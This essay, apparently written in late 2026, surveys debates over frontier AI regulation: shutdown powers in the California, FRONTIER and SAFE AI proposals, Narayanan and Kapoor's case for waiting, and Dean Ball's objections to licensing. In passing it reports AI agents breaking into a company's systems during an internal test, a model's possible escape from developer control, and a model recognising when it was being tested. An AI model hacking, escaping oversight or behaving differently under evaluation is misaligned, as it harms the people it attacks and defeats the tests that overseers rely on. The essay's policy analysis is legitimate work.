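By September 2026 the warnings had become much more urgent. A researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow down. He feared that AI agents acting together might seize the whole internet within a year, perhaps in six months, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches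 its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

Amodei's warning is a better example of the argument than the earlier letter because it forecasts a specific harm and gives a date, so events can prove it wrong. It also had more evidence behind it than the claims of 2023, because agents had already cooperated in an attack on a real company. But taking control of the internet is far harder than breaking into one company, and neither the simulated attacks nor the real incidents show that agents are close to doing it.

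Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown, asking on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that could bankrupt them. People who argue against their own financial interests deserve more trust than usual, but it is less clear that Amodei was doing this. A slowdown across all companies would take away little of Anthropic's lead and might keep smaller rivals from catching up.

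Anthropic's draft law is much narrower than the essay. According to CNA, Politico reported in October that the company had shown members of Congress a bill that would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk. The model would have to risk causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyber attack or its escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. A danger six to 12 months away might not count as imminent, so the bill might not let officials act on the forecast Amodei made a month earlier.

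### The proposals of November 2026

Three proposals in November would give officials more power to act before a disaster. None was law in early December.

California's Government Operations Agency produced the state's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with emergency officials and four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to meet state standards and undergo independent testing while they train, develop and deploy their models. The state could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

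Officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. UA.News reports that the order would take effect before a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it once the threat had passed, which would reduce the harm done by a false alarm.

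Several of the recommendations would give the state better evidence. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, had told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies because the auditors want to keep working with them.

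Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who was elected to succeed Newsom, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. He did not mention a cap on recursive self-improvement in the part of his statement that CalMatters quotes.

The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in July 2026, would give developers duties that depend on their size, including risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The secretary of commerce could issue an emergency order if a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill would also stop states from adding certain duties of their own.

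On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require companies to disclose and audit work on recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him. She had not published the revised text by late November.

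Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's summary. The bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more open, with civil penalties for violations. Officials could stop models that posed a "serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). States could adopt stronger rules. The three had not yet published the bill's text. Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a different proposal.

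| Proposal | What would let officials stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | Imminent catastrophe, or serious risk of losing control | No bill yet |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Original in committee; revised text unpublished |
| SAFE AI Act | Serious and immediate danger | Outline only |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident that has already occurred | In committee |
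| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training compute of at least 10^25 operations | In committee |

Most of these emergency powers would let officials act before a disaster, but not on a test score alone. Astra's perfect record against a simulated network does not show that a catastrophe is imminent, so officials would also need evidence about who might use the model or what it was doing. This requirement protects developers from arbitrary orders, but it also rules out some of the early restrictions that advocates want, because once a danger is imminent, there may be too little time to stop it.

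The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would forbid developers to train or modify models above a compute threshold until a new federal department had enough staff and had written safety rules, and people who recklessly broke some of its provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would cover models that companies had not released, but it would also stop work on models that no test had found dangerous. The EU uses the same threshold only to presume that a model poses systemic risk.

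The federal bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers, but Trump could veto them. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Democrats hold at least 259 of the 290 votes needed in the House and 56 of the 67 needed in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, so even a united party would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

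## The argument for waiting and for regulating uses instead

Many opponents of these bills accept that AI models have become very capable. They want governments to wait for evidence of harm before limiting which models a company may release, and meanwhile to regulate particular uses of AI, such as diagnosing patients. In their view, AI changes the world only as fast as people adopt it, which leaves time to respond. They add that a capable model is not necessarily dangerous, because defenders can use it too. They also fear that officials would abuse the power to block models, and that blocking them would deprive the public of useful tools and help China take the lead in AI.

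### Slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, contains the best-known version of the claim about adoption. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies, but over decades. A new method, such as the language model, first has to become a useful product. People and companies then have to decide to use it, and often to reorganise their work around it. Benchmarks measure progress in methods, but most of the effects come later, with adoption.

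Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

In dangerous work, the need for safety slows adoption further. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had partly "predicted" diagnoses that doctors had made. If a risky new use does spread, Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators to act, as they did after the US stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Automated trading probably contributed to that crash,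 and regulators responded with measures such as automatic pauses in trading.

Narayanan and Kapoor still hold this view. In the subtitle of a May 2025 essay, listed in their *At a glance*, they argued that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan said the framework was correct unless there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, and that he was not worried about that possibility. Experience in ordinary business still mostly supports him. In late 2026, a columnist wrote in Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* that AI was solving research problems in mathematics while his bank still lacked a chatbot that could sort out a money transfer.

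Kapoor and Narayanan concede, however, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of adoption. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but expected AI to become dangerous quickly in many fields.

AI companies can also use models before they are widely adopted. Anthropic uses unreleased models in its own research, and METR estimates that the pace of that research has about doubled. The 2025 essay treats risks as coming mainly from deployment instead of development, but the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during a developer's internal test. The essay also predicted that organisations would trust an AI system with important work only after it had proved reliable in less important work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had passed no such trial.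 Slow adoption is therefore a good reason not to restrict models for fear of sudden mass unemployment, but it offers little protection against hacking or accidents inside AI companies.

### Defences outside the model

Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts that the model does not have. A criminal planning to trick a company's employees might ask a model to collect public information about them, then ask separately for a persuasive email. Marketing departments make the same requests. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model strict enough to stop the criminal would be useless to many honest customers. They would rely mainly on email filters, browser warnings and staff training. Against biological attacks, they favour checks on people who buy dangerous materials or order synthetic DNA.

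Defenders can also use powerful tools. For years, programs called fuzzers have found flaws in software faster than any person could, by feeding it huge numbers of strange inputs until it fails. Anyone can download a fuzzer, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that fuzzers became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. They expect that restricting AI models would weaken defenders, while determined attackers would train their own.

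This is a good objection to treating a test score as a measure of danger, but it does not account for how long repairs take. Suppose a new model can find a flaw in hospital software within a day, and the hospitals need another 40 days to install a repair. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers have 40 days to use the flaw. If the software's maker gets the model 60 days before the public, the hospitals finish the repair 19 days before attackers get the model.

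That head start is a deployment restriction, so the argument about defenders supports some restrictions and opposes others. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this. They think voluntary testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time, and they call Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk.

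They disagree with advocates of restriction mainly about what to do with the time. Since open-weight models are only months behind, they want governments to spend heavily on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could pay experts to find flaws in public systems and hire trusted specialists to look for gaps in the controls on dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

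But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little to build these defences, because doing so requires money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies. Officials deciding about a particular model have to consider the defences that actually exist. If hospitals are still unprotected when a dangerous model is ready, that is a reason to delay it.

### Who should hold the power to block a model

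Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, takes the abilities of new models seriously but opposes licensing them. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, written after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, he called Mythos's hacking ability not very surprising and roughly on trend for a model of its size. He opposed an agency that would approve models the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He argued that frontier AI poses too wide a range of risks for one agency to understand, that both the AI industry and its opponents would pressure such an agency, and that whoever controlled it would have too much power over a technology used throughout the economy.

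When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's models that June, Ball complained that officials had given about 90 minutes' notice, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Foreign governments and companies had told him they feared that angry Americans would turn the models off, and he thought the order had proved them right. He also claimed that about 15 people were improvising the country's AI governance, as Richmond (2026) reports in *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI*. Ball had joined OpenAI by then, so he had an interest in the outcome, but he had argued against licensing before the move.

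Critics also suspected favouritism. The legal website Lawfare noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. The Indian newspaper Business Standard raised the possibility that the administration was pressuring a company that had tried to limit how the Pentagon used its technology. Neither point establishes the officials' motive. There was also a legal case for the order. The export lawyer Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and exist to govern products with both civilian and military uses.

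The improvised order is weak evidence against a licensing law, because a law could set clear rules in advance. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* makes this point about a separate White House request over Mythos, which Ball described as part of "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The White House had no specific legal authority to block the model and no set threshold for doing so, which Transformer blames on the absence of real regulation. Transformer also objects to private companies deciding alone how to deploy such models, as Anthropic did when it chose who could use Mythos.

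A law would not fully remove Ball's worry, since officials can apply a good standard selectively. Developers could appeal to a court, but a model may be near the frontier for only a few months, so a slow appeal would help little even if the developer won.

Kapoor and Narayanan offer a way to judge how much justification a measure needs. They consider a measure more "extraordinary" if it acts before anyone has shown harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal government processes. The table applies their criteria to four measures.

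| Measure | Acts before proven harm | Restricts the developer | Bypasses the legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's order against Anthropic | Yes | Yes, blocks access | Mostly, by a new use of an old law |
| Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 | Yes | Only if the developer takes part | Yes |
| Emergency order under the FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes, can stop all use | No, if Congress passes the bill |
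| California's SB 53 | Yes | Requires disclosure, not approval | No |

The Commerce Department's order comes closest to meeting all three criteria. The voluntary review is milder, though *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, calls it "not-so" voluntary.

Others worry more about the power of leading AI companies. After several of their chief executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, Vice President JD Vance said companies begging for regulation seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* argues that a slowdown would keep challengers away and that industry self-regulation could create a cartel.

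Laws can reduce this danger by exempting small developers, as California's does for most duties. But an exemption from paperwork would not help a company that depends on open-weight models if the law banned them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that relying on a few models is itself unsafe. If thousands of products use the same model, an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit it in all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

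### Lost benefits and the race with China

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, makes American dominance in AI a national goal and calls for removing regulations that hinder it. Trump postponed his voluntary review order in pursuit of the same goal. But Ball writes that the plan also gave prominence to the prospect of expert-level hacking.

In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball also argues that delays cost developers money, because AI companies earn back their costs mainly in the few months after a model's release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. If that period lasts four months, the 13 days between GPT-5.6's limited preview and its public release used up about 11% of it. Ball adds that investors are building data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell AI to nearly the whole world, not to 100 approved customers.

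The loss is smaller if every developer faces the same delay, because competing models also arrive later. A rule that covers only American companies cannot guarantee this. According to Mint, Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the leading American ones. If the gap is four months, a six-month American pause in development could eliminate it, provided Chinese developers kept their pace without new American models to learn from. A two-week delay in releasing a finished model would hardly change the gap, because the developer could keep working on the next one.

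80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could go on using the current ones. It predicts that those models will have large benefits that nobody has yet realised. This argument should persuade opponents of restriction who think adoption takes decades. If a hospital needs ten years to reorganise around AI, waiting two more months for a better model would do its patients little harm. The delay would matter more to a security team or a mathematician who could use the new abilities immediately.

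China may start restricting its models too. In mid-2026, Business Standard reported that China's commerce ministry had met technology companies to discuss limits on their best models, especially export bans. Chinese legal scholars were also considering a law that could restrict frontier systems to domestic release or withhold them from the public. It is unclear whether these talks will lead to anything. The US may already have been stricter than China at the time, as the AI safety commentator Daniel Eth claimed in a post quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

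Restrictions could help China even if they did not slow American research. A foreign bank that lost access to Fable 5 overnight has a reason to prefer a Chinese open-weight model that it can run on its own computers. This is a stronger argument against sudden orders based on nationality than against safety rules in general. A published standard that treats foreign and American customers alike would give the bank less reason to fear losing access again.

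People in the industry disagree about whether safety conflicts with competition. Brian Jackson of RAND makes risk management a core part of national strategy in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). A country that suffers a disaster may lose more time than one that took precautions. By contrast, Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026). Both have money at stake, since Nvidia benefits from selling chips in as many countries as possible and Anthropic benefits if its rivals have fewer chips.

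### Doubting the abilities and opposing the rules

Some people who doubt claims about AI's abilities still support regulation. Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of such claims, who objected to METR's time horizon, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that AI needed a safety review like the FDA's before wide release. He sees unreliability as a danger in itself. A chatbot that confidently gives false medical advice can hurt people because it is not at expert level.

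Ball expected models to become expert hackers and still opposes licensing them. Narayanan rejects the label of sceptic and told Persuasion that AI may prove as transformative as electricity. His case against restrictions depends on how societies absorb technology, not on models remaining weak.

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), Ben Lorica, who writes about data and AI, considers the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low and prefers to apply existing laws to each industry. But he also supports legal requirements for secure training, reports of serious incidents, and independent testing of models that companies use only internally.

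A new benchmark result will therefore change fewer minds about policy than the benchmark's makers may expect. Even if a model scored 100% on every cyber test, Ball could object that a licensing agency would have too much power. Marcus could still want a review of the product if researchers showed that the score came from contamination.

### Positions between waiting and restricting

Holden Karnofsky proposed in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that developers and governments agree on restrictions before a model needs them. If a model had a certain dangerous ability, its developer would have to put specified safeguards in place and delay the model until they were ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that customers could not easily get such help.

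People who think models will never reach that level can accept the commitment, because if they are right, it would require little beyond the testing. It also provides a plan for people who expect models to reach that level next year. The capability thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow this pattern.

The commitment works only if a test can detect the ability and the developer keeps its word. 80,000 Hours reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also reports that OpenAI revised its framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A law could make the commitment binding on every company it covers, but officials would have to enforce it, which raises Ball's concern about power again.

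Ball instead proposes national transparency rules, more money for government testing, and independent private organisations that check whether companies' safety claims are true. California's SB 53 already uses part of this approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats the law as a first step and recommends that California improve its testing and incident reporting.

Inspectors are useful only if they are free to displease the companies they inspect. Lorica gives the example of credit rating agencies, which took payment from banks and gave high ratings to bad mortgage investments before the financial crisis. He would prefer something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested products against independent standards. Someone other than the inspector also needs the power to intervene if the inspector finds a serious danger and the company releases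 the model anyway.

Rules for particular uses avoid many of these difficulties. A health regulator can require the maker of a sepsis tool to show that the tool works in ordinary hospitals, using only the information doctors have before a diagnosis. The test concerns one task, the people at risk are known, and the regulator can withdraw the tool without affecting programmers or schools. Clear rules can also speed up adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor point to small drones, whose use grew quickly after the US aviation regulator set rules for them in 2016.

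A review in the law journal Jotwell notes that their case for waiting also leaves room for laws on AI's present harms, such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs. But a rule on how hospitals use AI does not stop someone from using a general-purpose model to attack a hospital. Criminals do not apply for approval, and the police can punish them only after the harm has happened. Regulating uses therefore works best where the user is an identifiable organisation that wants to stay within the law.

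It also leaves open what to do about AI research inside the companies. In early December 2026 Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and Parekh reports that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version internally. Lorica had asked a month earlier what such rules would cover. It is unclear whether they would apply when a coding agent improves part of a training program, or runs experiments and picks the best result. Without a workable definition, a company could slow down the activities named in the law and speed up the rest.

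### How much evidence to demand

Nearly everyone in this debate says that policy should rest on evidence, but they say it for different purposes. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, titled one of its articles *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. The *Science* paper *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should help produce the missing evidence rather than do nothing. It recommends that they encourage tests before release, require more transparency, track harms afterwards and protect independent researchers from legal threats.

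Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that too high a standard of proof makes governments systematically neglect some risks. Industries have also used calls for evidence to delay regulation, as in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. Casper and colleagues argue that AI regulation should first aim to find and study the risks, and they set out 15 goals for doing so.

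The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest, since both recommend rules that generate evidence. Such rules are necessary because companies hold much of the evidence, as METR's investigation of Anthropic showed. If governments wait for proof of danger before requiring disclosure, they may never get that proof.

Policymakers still have to decide what to do before better evidence is available. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual method of multiplying the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds, but neither method works for an AI catastrophe. Forecasters' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever side is right, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

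They are right that a calculation based on a guessed probability does not measure the risk. But officials who let a company release a model are also judging the chance of disaster, even if they never state it. A break-even figure can show what that judgement must be. If a delay is worthwhile only when the chance exceeds 2.5%, someone who opposes it must think the chance is lower, dispute the costs, or object to the restriction on principle.

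A demand for evidence can delay action indefinitely if nobody says what evidence would be enough. A company could dismiss the trial of 153 novices as too small, then object that a larger one used last year's models. To avoid this, people who favour waiting could name in advance a result that would change their minds, such as a trial in which AI tripled novices' success rate. Narayanan and Kapoor come close when they call the speed of adoption a key measure to track and urge policymakers to be ready to change course. Tracking adoption would give good warning of sudden changes in employment, but little warning of an attack by someone who had downloaded a model the day before.
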